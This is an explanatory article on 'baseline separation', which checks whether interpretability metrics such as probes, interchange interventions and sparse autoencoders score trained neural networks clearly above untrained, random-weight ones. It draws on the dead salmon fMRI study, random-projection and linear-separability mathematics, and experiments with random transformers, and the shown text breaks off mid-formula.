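# Baseline separation: testing whether an AI metric can tell trained models from untrained ones

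## What the comparison with an untrained model is for

Baseline separation is a check on metrics for neural networks, the kind of program behind current chatbots and image recognisers. A metric is a procedure that takes a network and some data and returns a score meant to show a property of the network, such as that it keeps track of grammar or that one part of it detects faces. Researchers run the same procedure on a trained network and a comparable untrained one and see whether the scores clearly differ. Most of the evidence comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside networks.

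Suppose that a metric with a scale from 0 to 1 gives a trained network 0.48. That score alone is not enough to determine whether the network has the property being measured. If an untrained copy of the network scores 0.22, training has more than doubled the score, and that increase needs an explanation. If the untrained copy scores 0.44, the network scores almost as high without any training, and the difference of 0.04 may depend on which sentences the researchers happened to test.

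### Networks before and after training

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by the network's weights, adds the results in many combinations, and passes a new list to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's units. The numbers a network computes internally for a particular input are its activations. These change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training.

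A network computes with numbers, so a language model has to convert text into numbers before the first layer. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. Before training, the designers fix the architecture: the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect.

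Before training, developers usually draw a network's weights at random, with a spread that keeps the activations from becoming too small or too large as they pass through the layers. This is called random initialisation. Training then runs the network on a very large number of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a trained image network, in which the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects.

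An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are random and its outputs have no practical use. It still produces activations in every layer for every input, so a metric computed from activations will return a score.

### Four sources of a score

One common metric is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations. High accuracy can have several causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the network has learned about nouns and verbs.

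Part of a probe's accuracy comes from the data. Many words are almost always nouns, so a probe can predict parts of speech well from any activations that preserve the word's identity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, reports that in BERT, an early language model from Google, much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers.

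The architecture matters too. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received instead of replacing it. Traces of the original token can therefore persist through many layers, whatever the weights are.

The metric itself can also supply much of the score if it has a flexible enough fitted part, meaning a part that researchers train or search for. A probe is one such part. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or whether the probe has "just learned the task". They tested this by giving each word an arbitrary label, the same in every context, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. Probes with similar accuracy on the real linguistic task differed widely in their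 accuracy on the arbitrary one.

Metrics that go beyond prediction and intervene on the network can also have fitted parts. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often swapping parts of a network's activations between inputs changes its output as a proposed algorithm predicts. To decide which parts to swap, researchers first fit an alignment map, a function that transforms the activations so that parts of them correspond to the algorithm's variables. With non-linear maps, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, obtained an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned no algorithm.

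The last source is what training added, and it is the only one that supports a claim about learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) make this a general requirement in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They say that an interpretability method's metrics should distinguish features that a network learned in training from artefacts of the data or the architecture.

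The comparison with an untrained model follows from this list. Researchers keep the data, the architecture and the fitting procedure the same and change only the weights. The first three sources can still produce whatever they would without training, so a clear difference between the two scores points to training. However, the four contributions do not simply add up. A flexible probe may get more out of trained activations than out of random ones, in which case the probe and the training produced the extra accuracy jointly. It is therefore safer to read the difference as an increase over one particular baseline than as the exact amount the network learned.

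### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of this kind of problem comes from neuroscience and gave the AI version its nickname. In 2005, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the psychologist Craig Bennett bought a salmon at a market and put it in a brain scanner about an hour later. He and his colleagues were developing scanning protocols at Dartmouth College and wanted a test object with several types of tissue. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* reports that they had already tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen.

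In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe showing a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. They scanned it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The analysis tested each voxel separately for a change in signal while the photographs were on display.

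When Bennett analysed the data in 2008, for a presentation on false positives, 16 of the 8,064 voxels passed the test, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. The test used a threshold common in brain research, which a voxel with no real response has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Across 8,064 voxels, chance alone would produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also tend to vary together, so false positives form clusters, and counting only clusters gives little protection against them. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much more lenient thresholds.

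Bennett and colleagues objected to skipping correction for multiple comparisons, not to brain imaging itself. In the journal version of the study, they counted how many fMRI papers from 2008 had applied a correction. The share was 74% in *NeuroImage* and 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, with three other journals in or near that range. Scientific American reported that by the time the study won an Ig Nobel Prize, the researchers put the share of uncorrected studies at about 10%, though it is unclear how much of the fall was due to their study.

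An untrained network serves the same purpose in AI research as the dead salmon did in brain imaging. In both cases, researchers run the full analysis on a subject that cannot have the property they are looking for, and the analysis still reports it. The same result from a living volunteer or a trained network is then not enough on its own to show that the property is there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment closely modeled on the salmon study. A BERT model with fully random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and many directions in its activations are tested for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some directions pass the usual threshold, though correcting for the number of tests would be expected to remove them.

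The analogy with the salmon is misleading beyond this point. The salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, and its apparent response was noise that came from running thousands of tests without correcting for their number. An untrained network does compute its activations from the input, so they contain information about it. A probe that reads parts of speech from random layers has found real information, and the result will hold up with new sentences and a strict correction for multiple tests. The mistake is to credit the result to learning. Heap and colleagues found that a method for finding interpretable features scored well on random networks, and they allow that the method may be accurately describing the simple computation a random network performs.

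Uncorrected multiple comparisons are therefore only one cause of high scores on untrained models, and the easiest to remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the harder cases as those where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. Adjusting for the number of tests won't reveal these cases, so researchers have to run the randomised network to find them.

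### Where the name comes from

Researchers compared trained networks with random ones well before the practice was called "baseline separation"; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies precursors in work on probes from 2018 and 2019. The term comes from Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims that a particular component of a network carries out a particular computation. The framework groups its criteria under five types of validity, and baseline separation is the third criterion under measurement validity, labeled M3. The formal specification, Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity*, is dated 16 May 2026.

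The criterion concerns IIA, and its worked example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. After "the keys", the network should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If one component encodes that the subject is plural, copying that part of its activations into a run on "the key" should make "are" more likely relative to "is". The framework gives an IIA of 0.48 for a component in layer 8.

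*Mechanistic Validity*'s Criterion M3 (Baseline Separation) requires a metric's score to be at least 0.10 above the higher of two baselines and to remain stable when researchers split the test prompts differently. Whether a fixed margin of 0.10 makes sense depends on the statistics of the gap between the score and the baseline. For the untrained-model baseline, researchers repeat the whole procedure on the same architecture with random weights. For the random-vector baseline, they keep the trained model but replace the directions in activation space that supposedly carry the information with random directions.

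Mechanistic Validity argues that random vectors are needed because GPT-2 Small represents each token with 768 numbers, and a random direction in such a large space will partly line up with the relevant one by accident. This argument is weak, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Mechanistic Validity gives a better reason in *E — How to Report a Baseline*, which is that the alignment map has enough freedom to fit noise. On that reading, the random-vector baseline mainly measures how much the fitted map contributes.

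The criterion also requires a third figure, the range of published scores for the same task (0.40 to 0.60 in the example). The formal specification strongly recommends including this range but does not require it.

None of the baseline values in the example has been measured. The M3 page gives expected values of roughly 0.25 to 0.35 for random vectors and 0.15 to 0.25 for the untrained model, and marks both as still to be computed. Its illustration uses 0.31 and 0.22, which would put the score of 0.48 above the higher baseline by 0.17. The same page mentions 0.44 as a possible random-vector result, which would make the score fail. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity uses hypothetical values of 0.38 and 0.33. The margin is then exactly 0.10, which meets the M3 page's threshold of "at least 0.10" but not the formal specification, which requires a gap over random vectors of more than 0.10. The framework's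 template for reporting baselines lists both values for this component as "not yet computed", so its leading example has yet to meet the criterion. The criterion is useful because it states clearly what to compare, but the example provides no evidence about how real networks score.

### Other meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has at least three other meanings in machine learning, so a paper can report a baseline without having tested an untrained model.

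One kind of baseline is the earlier method that a new one has to beat on a leaderboard. M3's range of published scores is a baseline of this kind. An IIA of 0.48 is typical when published scores run from 0.40 to 0.60, but if untrained models also score in that range, neither the new score nor the published ones show that a model has learned anything.

The word "baseline" is also used with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction. Some of these methods compare the input with a neutral reference, such as an entirely black image, which their users call the baseline. This baseline is a setting inside the metric, and the network being examined is the trained one throughout.

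Chance level, the score that guessing would get, is the baseline most easily confused with an untrained model. It is 50% for a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, but a probe on an untrained network often scores higher because the network still processes the input. A probe that reaches 70% on a trained model therefore beats chance but may not beat the untrained baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a case in which the result depends on which baseline is used. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of a trained BERT. Compared with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, their advantage was not statistically significant at any layer, although it tended to grow towards the later layers.

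## Why untrained networks can score well

Untrained networks can score well on a metric for two reasons. Random layers keep much of the information in their input, so a metric may detect information that is really there. Many metrics also have a fitted part flexible enough to find a pattern in almost anything.

### How random layers keep information

The simplest case is a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights. Such a layer changes the distances between inputs surprisingly little. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) explains the basic result, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For any N points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, some function maps the points into m dimensions, with m proportional to ln(N)/ε², and changes the squared distance between any two of them by at most the fraction ε. A suitably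 scaled random projection does this with high probability if m is large enough.

The documentation page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in a widely used machine-learning library, gives an explicit bound:

m ≥ 4 ln(N) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 1,000 sentences and a tolerance of 30%, the bound is 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. A random projection into 768 dimensions can keep all 499,500 squared distances between the sentences within 30% of their original values, no matter how many dimensions the sentences started with. The distances themselves shrink by at most 16% or grow by at most 14%. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, a million sentences need only twice as many dimensions as a thousand.

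A random layer roughly preserves the distance between two inputs because the errors in its outputs average out. When the layer is applied to the difference between the inputs, each output is a random weighted sum of the numbers in that difference. The square of one output may be much too large or too small, but the squared distance after projection adds up 768 such squares, and most of the errors cancel. For a typical pair, the relative error has a standard deviation of only about 5%. *Random Matrices and Matrix Completion* (2016) bounds the probability of an error larger than t by 2·exp(−(m/2)(t²/2 − t³/3)), where m is the number of outputs. With m = 768 and t = 0.3, that is about two in a million per pair, or just under one expected failure among all 499,500 pairs. The bound therefore guarantees only that at least one projection keeps every distance within the tolerance. A particular random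 projection may still fail, although the true risk is lower than the bound suggests.

Freksen points out that the random projection can be drawn before the data exist, so it doesn't have to be fitted to them. It also roughly preserves dot products, and a linear probe works by taking the dot product of the activations with a fixed direction. If some direction separates nouns from verbs in the input, its projected version will separate them almost as well, provided the gap between the two groups is larger than the error in the dot products.

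The Johnson–Lindenstrauss result covers only linear maps, but real networks also have non-linear steps between their linear maps. A common one sets every negative number to zero, which loses information in any single unit but much less across a whole layer. If the weights are random and centred on zero, two different inputs get the same value from a unit only when both come out as zero, which has a chance of at most one half. The chance of this happening in all 768 units is at most one in 2⁷⁶⁸, so different inputs almost always get different activations.

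However, a simple probe may not easily separate activations even when they differ. Over many layers, random weights with a badly chosen spread can push inputs so close together that little usable difference remains. An untrained network's score also depends on the property being probed. A trace of the word is often enough to predict its part of speech, but a property that depends on how several words combine is harder to predict unless the random layers happen to compute something useful about the combination.

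### Random filters in image networks

In image recognition, layers with random weights often compute something useful, mostly because of the network's architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so each result depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. A pooling step then combines neighbouring results. This preference for local patterns is part of the design, so the network has it before training starts.

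An early surprising result came from Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* As Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) report in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, a linear classifier on one convolutional layer with random filters recognised 53% of the images in Caltech101, a collection of photographs in about a hundred categories. Training the filters raised the figure only to 54.2%.

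To explain why untrained networks can score well, Saxe and colleagues analysed a layer that squares a filter's responses at neighbouring positions and adds them up. They proved that if the filter wraps around the edges of the image, the input that activates the layer most is a regular pattern of stripes, whatever the filter. Any filter is a mixture of stripe patterns of different widths and orientations. Because the responses are squared, the layer responds most when the input puts all its energy into the strongest pattern in that mixture. A random filter also has a strongest pattern, so the layer responds selectively to stripes of one width and orientation even without training. The position of the stripes makes no difference, because the layer adds up the responses from all positions. Without the wrap-around, stripes are still close to the best input. This selectivity and tolerance of small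 shifts are both known to help object recognition, and neither requires learning here.

To check that convolution mattered, they compared these networks with versions that used a different random filter at each position. Across 11 architectures, using the same filter at every position raised accuracy modestly, by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale images from NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and 1.5 points on greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The versions without shared filters still did significantly better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which scored 72.6% on NORB and 28.2% on CIFAR-10. Random layers can thus preserve information and also make it easier for a linear classifier to use.

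Training improved every architecture that Saxe and colleagues tested. On the greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the best trained network reached 59.5%, against 53.2% for the best random one. However, many trained networks scored lower than random networks with a better architecture. On the full NORB images, a random network reached 95.2%, above the 94.4% that Jarrett and colleagues had reported for a trained convolutional network. In 2011, Saxe and colleagues suggested that researchers report the performance of random weights alongside that of trained ones, to separate what the architecture contributes from what learning does. This is essentially baseline separation applied to classification accuracy.

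### Random transformers with trained embeddings

A transformer's architecture is less closely tied to one kind of data, but its random layers are useful too. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of small transformers at their random initial weights. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a prediction. For the task of checking whether parentheses balance, they trained about 90,000 weights and left 25 million random.

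The other tasks were adding two numbers modulo 199, adding two ten-digit numbers, and a "needle in a haystack" task, in which the network reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values and then recalls the value that followed a given marker. The table shows the median test accuracy over ten random initialisations. All the networks have two layers, and width is the number of activations per token.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
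|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

The wide networks with random layers solved all four tasks. A fully trained LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time, scored only 53% on ten-digit addition. Some of the random transformers also developed attention patterns like those researchers had described in fully trained models. In these patterns, one layer links each value to its marker, and the next layer uses that link to find the answer.

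Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers already contain versions of the required computations, and that the trained embeddings steer the input into a small part of the activation space where those computations take place. In the modular addition task, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 64% of the variation in activations after the first random layer, compared with 22% in the fully trained network. As this explanation would predict, when they trained embeddings to make a random transformer imitate another small transformer, the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32.

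Networks with random layers also did poorly on tasks that require storing a lot of information. When memorising 262,144 arbitrary associations, one got 4.5% right, while a fully trained network got 80.5%. On simple children's stories, the random transformer wrote largely grammatical but mostly nonsensical text. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 2.64, against 1.35 for full training. These losses are roughly equivalent to choosing the next token from 14 and 4 equally likely options, respectively.

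The embeddings in these models were trained, so the results do not mean that an ordinary untrained model would score 100%. Zhong and Andreas also tested a variant in which they trained only the unembedding, which is the closest match to a probe on an untrained model. It scored 17.7% on the needle task and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. It scored 92.3% on parentheses, but even a much simplified transformer without normal attention scored 97.3% on that task. The perfect scores came from training the embeddings to suit the random layers. This worked far better in wide networks, which had more random computations to choose from and more embedding weights to adjust.

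### How many labellings a probe can fit

The second reason for high scores is the fitted part of the metric. A linear probe multiplies each of the d activations by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is a plane through the origin of the activation space. Fitting the probe turns this plane until the "yes" training examples are on one side and the "no" examples are on the other.

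There are 2ᴺ ways to label N examples "yes" or "no", and nearly all of them are meaningless. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labelings for which a plane through the origin can separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) outlines his argument, which adds the examples one at a time.

Let C(N, d) be the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions, and add one more point. For some of the existing labellings, a plane that separates the old points can also pass exactly through the new one. Tilting that plane slightly puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings turns into two. For every other labelling, the new point can fall on only one side, so the labelling remains one. Forcing the plane through the new point uses up one dimension of freedom, which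 means that C(N, d−1) labellings double. This gives the rule

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single point can go on either side, so C(1, d) = 2. Working up from there, C(N, d) is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "N−1 choose i" for i from 0 to d−1. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the share of all labellings that a plane can separate:

share = P(Binomial(N−1, ½) ≤ d−1)

This is the probability that N−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d−1 heads. For three points in two dimensions, the probability of at most one head in two tosses is three quarters, so a line through the origin can separate six of the eight labellings.

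If a network has 768 activations per sentence, a linear probe can fit practically any labelling of 1,000 sentences, including a random one. The probability that no plane separates a random labelling equals the probability of getting 768 or more heads in 999 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so this probability is below 10⁻⁶⁷. Perfect accuracy on these sentences is therefore no evidence that the network represents anything about them.

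With N = 2d, or 1,536 sentences, a probe can fit exactly half of all labellings, because getting at most 767 heads in 1,535 tosses means getting fewer heads than tails. The share falls sharply around this point, from about 99.99% at 1,400 sentences to about 0.003% at 1,700 and roughly one in 10²⁵ at 2,000. A probe that perfectly separates 2,000 training examples must therefore have found some regularity.

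Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position (no d of them are linearly dependent). Random points satisfy this with probability 1, but real data often do not. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to data that occupy only a small part of the available space, and find that fewer labellings are then separable. For example, if the activations for 1,000 sentences lie in general position within a 300-dimensional subspace, the effective d is 300 and a linear probe can fit almost none of the possible labellings. The 768 activations therefore give only an upper limit on the probe's flexibility. Trained and untrained networks may spread the same sentences over different numbers of dimensions, so the same probe can be more flexible on one than on the other.

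### What held-out data removes

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used for fitting. A probe that has fitted 1,000 coin-toss labels will get about half of any new labels right, because the old labels contain no information about the new ones. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding on modular addition, accuracy was 47.9% on the training examples but 0.4% on the held-out ones, about what guessing among 199 answers would give.

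Testing a probe on held-out data does not prevent it from scoring well by using input information that random layers preserve. An untrained network's weights stay fixed, so the word "keys" in a new sentence produces activations in or near the same region as before, and a probe that has learned to label that region as a noun will be right again.

Flexibility can also cause problems that held-out data does not reveal. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, took 20 trained vision models and fitted a linear transformation of each one's activations to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial judgements with a realistic amount of noise, fitted all 20 models to these from scratch, and checked which predicted judgements about new images best. Even with millions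 of judgements, the model that had generated the data came first less than 80% of the time, though this was far above the 5% expected from guessing. The fit had removed some of the differences between the networks that the comparison was supposed to detect.

Held-out data also loses some of its value when researchers use it to choose among fits. Suppose they test several useless rules on 100 held-out sentences, half labeled yes and half no. Each rule will get 50 right, give or take 5. If they report only the best rule, they can expect about 58 correct answers after trying ten independent rules on the same network, 66 after a thousand and 74 after a million.

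When a metric searches over many possible fits and reports the best one, its score depends on the size of the search as well as on the network. The search may run over the weights of a probe, the units of a large dictionary of features or the possible alignment maps between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted search over alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm. Testing an untrained model can show how much of a score comes from the search, but only if researchers search it as widely as the trained one.

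## Choosing and building the untrained comparison

An untrained comparison can be anything from a network with entirely random weights to a trained network with one part scrambled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options and asks researchers to report which one they used, because each tests something different. The table covers the main options and some related controls that leave the trained network intact. A block is one of the repeated layers of a transformer.

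| Comparison | How to make it | What stays the same | What a gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial checkpoint | Load the weights saved before the first training step | Architecture and exact starting weights | Training changed the score |
| Fresh initialisation | Draw new weights by the original recipe, ideally several times | Architecture and recipe | Training changed the score by more than random draws differ from each other |
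| Re-randomised model | Replace every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance | Architecture and overall size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their size |
| Re-randomised model with trained embeddings | Do the same, but keep the embeddings and unembedding | Also whatever the embeddings learned | The trained layers contribute to the score |
| One re-randomised block | Replace the weights of a single block | All other trained weights | The score depends on what that block learned |
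| Partly trained checkpoint | Load weights saved during training | Architecture, starting weights and early training | Later training changed the score |
| Random rotation | Apply one random rotation to all activations in a layer | All distances and angles between activations | The individual units matter, not just the geometry |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and refit the metric | The trained network and its activations | The activations carry information about the real labels |
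| Random vectors | Put random directions in place of the claimed ones | The trained network and its activations | The claimed directions do more than arbitrary ones |
| Frozen fitted part | Leave the metric's fitted part at its random starting values | The trained network and its activations | Fitting the metric improved the score |
| Noise input | Feed the trained network a new random vector for every token | The trained weights | The metric can fail |

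### Randomising the whole network

Some developers publish the weights their model had before the first training step. The Pythia models, a family of open language models in many sizes, include such a checkpoint, which Heap and colleagues call "Step-0". A checkpoint like this gives the cleanest comparison because the trained model started from exactly those weights. However, each model usually has only one, so it can't show how much untrained networks vary between random initializations.

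Researchers who know how the weights were originally initialised, including their spread in each layer, can draw fresh weights as often as they like. Those who don't can take the spread from the trained weights. Heap and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The result is not quite untrained, because it keeps the mean and variance of each trained matrix, but all other learned structure in the matrix is gone, including which weights are large and how they work together. In a second version, they kept the trained embeddings and unembedding and randomised the rest.

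### Changing one part of the comparison

Re-randomising a single block tests a narrower claim, such as that block 8 computes whether a subject is plural. A drop in the score shows that the block's learned weights matter, but it can be hard to interpret if the metric is measured on later blocks or the final output. Later blocks then receive activations unlike those in training, so the score may fall because of this disruption rather than because block 8 held the information. Measuring directly after the randomised block avoids this problem. Researchers have also randomised image classifiers layer by layer to test saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image mattered to a prediction.

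A partly trained checkpoint shows when a property appeared, but it is a poor substitute for an untrained model because it has already learned something. If it scores as high as the finished model, the property may have developed early in training.

Random rotation is useful only for some metrics. A refitted linear probe will normally score the same after the rotation, whatever the network has learned, because rotating both the activations and the probe's direction leaves their dot product unchanged. Rotation is informative for claims about single units, such as "unit 300 responds to place names", because it turns every unit into a mixture of all the old ones. If the mixtures score as well as the originals, the network's own units are not special.

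Shuffling the labels gives the standard permutation test from statistics. The shuffled scores measure how well the probe can fit by chance, so a higher score with the real labels shows that the activations contain information about them. An untrained network can also pass this test, because random layers preserve information about their input, so passing doesn't show that the network learned anything.

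Comparing a method's chosen directions with random vectors tests whether the chosen ones are better than others. The source of the random vectors matters because activations may hardly vary along an arbitrary direction, which makes it easy to beat. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* uses a harder comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. The paper applies one to a small network that forecasts implied volatility, a measure of how much traders expect a price to move. The usual checks found five families of concepts that were stable across random seeds. The paper then compares the effects of intervening on selected latents with the effects of intervening on randomly chosen latents from the same dictionary.

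Only one of the five families had a larger effect on the forecasts than the random latents did. That family concerned how far an option's strike price is from the current price, and its effect was 4.49 times that of the random latents. Probes could predict several of the other families' quantities from the autoencoder's activations, but the forecasts did not depend on those families' latents more than on random ones.

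Researchers can also test a metric by freezing the part that is normally fitted to the network. For example, a sparse autoencoder could keep a fixed dictionary of random directions instead of learning one. If it scores nearly as well as an autoencoder with a trained dictionary, the score depends little on the learned directions. Researchers can run this test on a trained network without building an untrained one.

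The noise-input control also tests the metric. Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise, so two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. They expected their interpretability score to fall to chance. If a metric still scores well on such input, its score does not depend on the text, and comparing models with it will not be informative. But beating this control is not evidence of learning, because an untrained network with ordinary input would probably beat it too.

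Compute is rarely a reason to skip these comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that none of them requires retraining the network when the metric is applied after training. Rotations, single re-randomised blocks and shuffled labels need at most one extra pass of the data through the network. Refitting the metric for each comparison takes more compute, a small amount for a probe but a considerable amount for a large sparse autoencoder.

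### When size alone produces the gap

Initial weights often differ from trained weights in scale, and some metrics reflect only this difference. If training only doubled every activation in a layer, the distance between any two inputs' activations would double and a squared error in the same units would quadruple, although the layer would contain the same information. Heap and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own data, where some measurements were closer to the trained model's on the re-randomised models than on Step-0.

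Metrics that ignore scale, such as the angle between two activation vectors, solve only part of the problem, because the size of the weights affects what the activations contain as well as how large they are. If a transformer's initial weights are small, its layers add little to the embeddings, and the last layer's output is close to a copy of them. Larger random weights mix the input more thoroughly. It helps to run both the initial checkpoint and the re-randomised model. If the trained model clearly beats the initial checkpoint but not the re-randomised model, the size of the weights probably explains much of its lead over the initial checkpoint.

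Scale can also favour the untrained network. In *PISCES*, Lee and March (2026) describe an autoencoder that looks for disturbances in the solar wind. It compresses and rebuilds each hour of measurements, then gives a high anomaly score to the hours it rebuilds badly. They used average precision to measure how well this score ranked hours with catalogued events above the rest. A random ranking would get about 0.12, while eleven trained networks averaged 0.306 and four untrained ones averaged 0.337.

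The untrained networks did well because their output was almost zero. In two of them, the output had less than 0.5% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the input, compared with 96.4% for a trained network. Their error was therefore close to the size of the signal itself, and large values are a reasonable sign of a disturbance. Ranking the hours by the size of the measurements, without any network, gave 0.341. The untrained score was thus far above chance for a reason unrelated to the architecture's ability to model the solar wind. A baseline with no network is also worth computing, since it can expose this kind of shortcut.

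The trained networks overtook the untrained ones, with an average of 0.376, once Lee and March weakened the connections that carry details of the input past the compressed middle of the network. They used separate validation data to choose how much to weaken these connections, and the same procedure barely changed the untrained networks' scores. But they designed this change after seeing results on the test data, so the improvement needs confirmation on new data.

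*PISCES* also shows two ways to handle normalisation in an untrained network. Many image and signal networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each activation and divides by its typical spread. The network stores these averages and spreads during training. If researchers randomise the weights but keep the stored values, the network will correct for activations it no longer produces. Lee and March reset the stored values in four untrained networks, so that the normalisation layers passed their input on unchanged. In two others, they estimated new values by running training data through the random weights. Average precision was 0.337 with the first method and 0.339 with the second, so the choice made little difference here. It could matter more in a deep network, where normalisation keeps activations from shrinking or growing from layer to layer.

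Language models mostly normalise each input on its own and store no averages, but their normalisation steps do have learned scaling factors. Researchers should decide explicitly whether to reset these. Lee and March prepared the input data the same way for trained and untrained networks, because otherwise they would have been comparing the two on different data.

### From "is anything there?" to "did these layers add it?"

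Keeping the trained embeddings makes the comparison stricter, because the embeddings are also a product of training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much this matters with an experiment in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places. The probes used the activations of Pythia-160m, a model with about 160 million weights, as it processed the places' names. They were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. Always guessing the average location gives an R² of about 0.

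R² was already about 0.45 at the embeddings, before any transformer block had processed the names. Compared with guessing, this is strong evidence that the model contains information about where places are, but it is no evidence that the blocks computed any of that information. To test the blocks, the experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks 100 times. R² then fell from 0.45 at the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last random block. The trained model's final layers scored above that by about 25 times the typical variation between the random versions.

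The stricter comparison therefore still finds an effect of training in the blocks, but a smaller one than the comparison with guessing suggests. Random blocks blur the information in the embeddings, so trained blocks could beat the 0.38 baseline just by preserving it. A trained network with an R² of 0.42, for example, would beat the random blocks and still be worse than its own embeddings. To claim that the blocks added geographical information in a form that a linear probe can read, researchers would also need a score above the embeddings' own 0.45.

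The comparison should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is "the model learned where places are", the comparison model should have all its weights randomised, including the embeddings. If the claim is "the later layers build a map", it should keep the trained embeddings and randomise the rest, and the score at the embeddings should serve as a second baseline.

### Floors for tests of behaviour

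An untrained language model is of little use as a comparison for benchmarks of behaviour, which score what a model writes or does. It picks tokens more or less at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it writes gibberish, gets almost nothing right on any test that requires a written answer, and loses to any working language model. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with one standard score for sparse autoencoders, which measures how much a model's predictions worsen when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A random model predicts badly either way, so the score is meaningless for it.

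A behavioural benchmark needs a baseline that its grading procedure can score but that lacks the ability being tested. The simplest is random guessing. On a test of n questions with m options each, a guesser gets n/m right on average. But researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best score from t prompts should be compared with the best score from t random guessers.

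If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, then t independent guessers all get at most k right with probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best of them gets exactly k right is the difference between two neighbouring values, which gives

expected best accuracy = (1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

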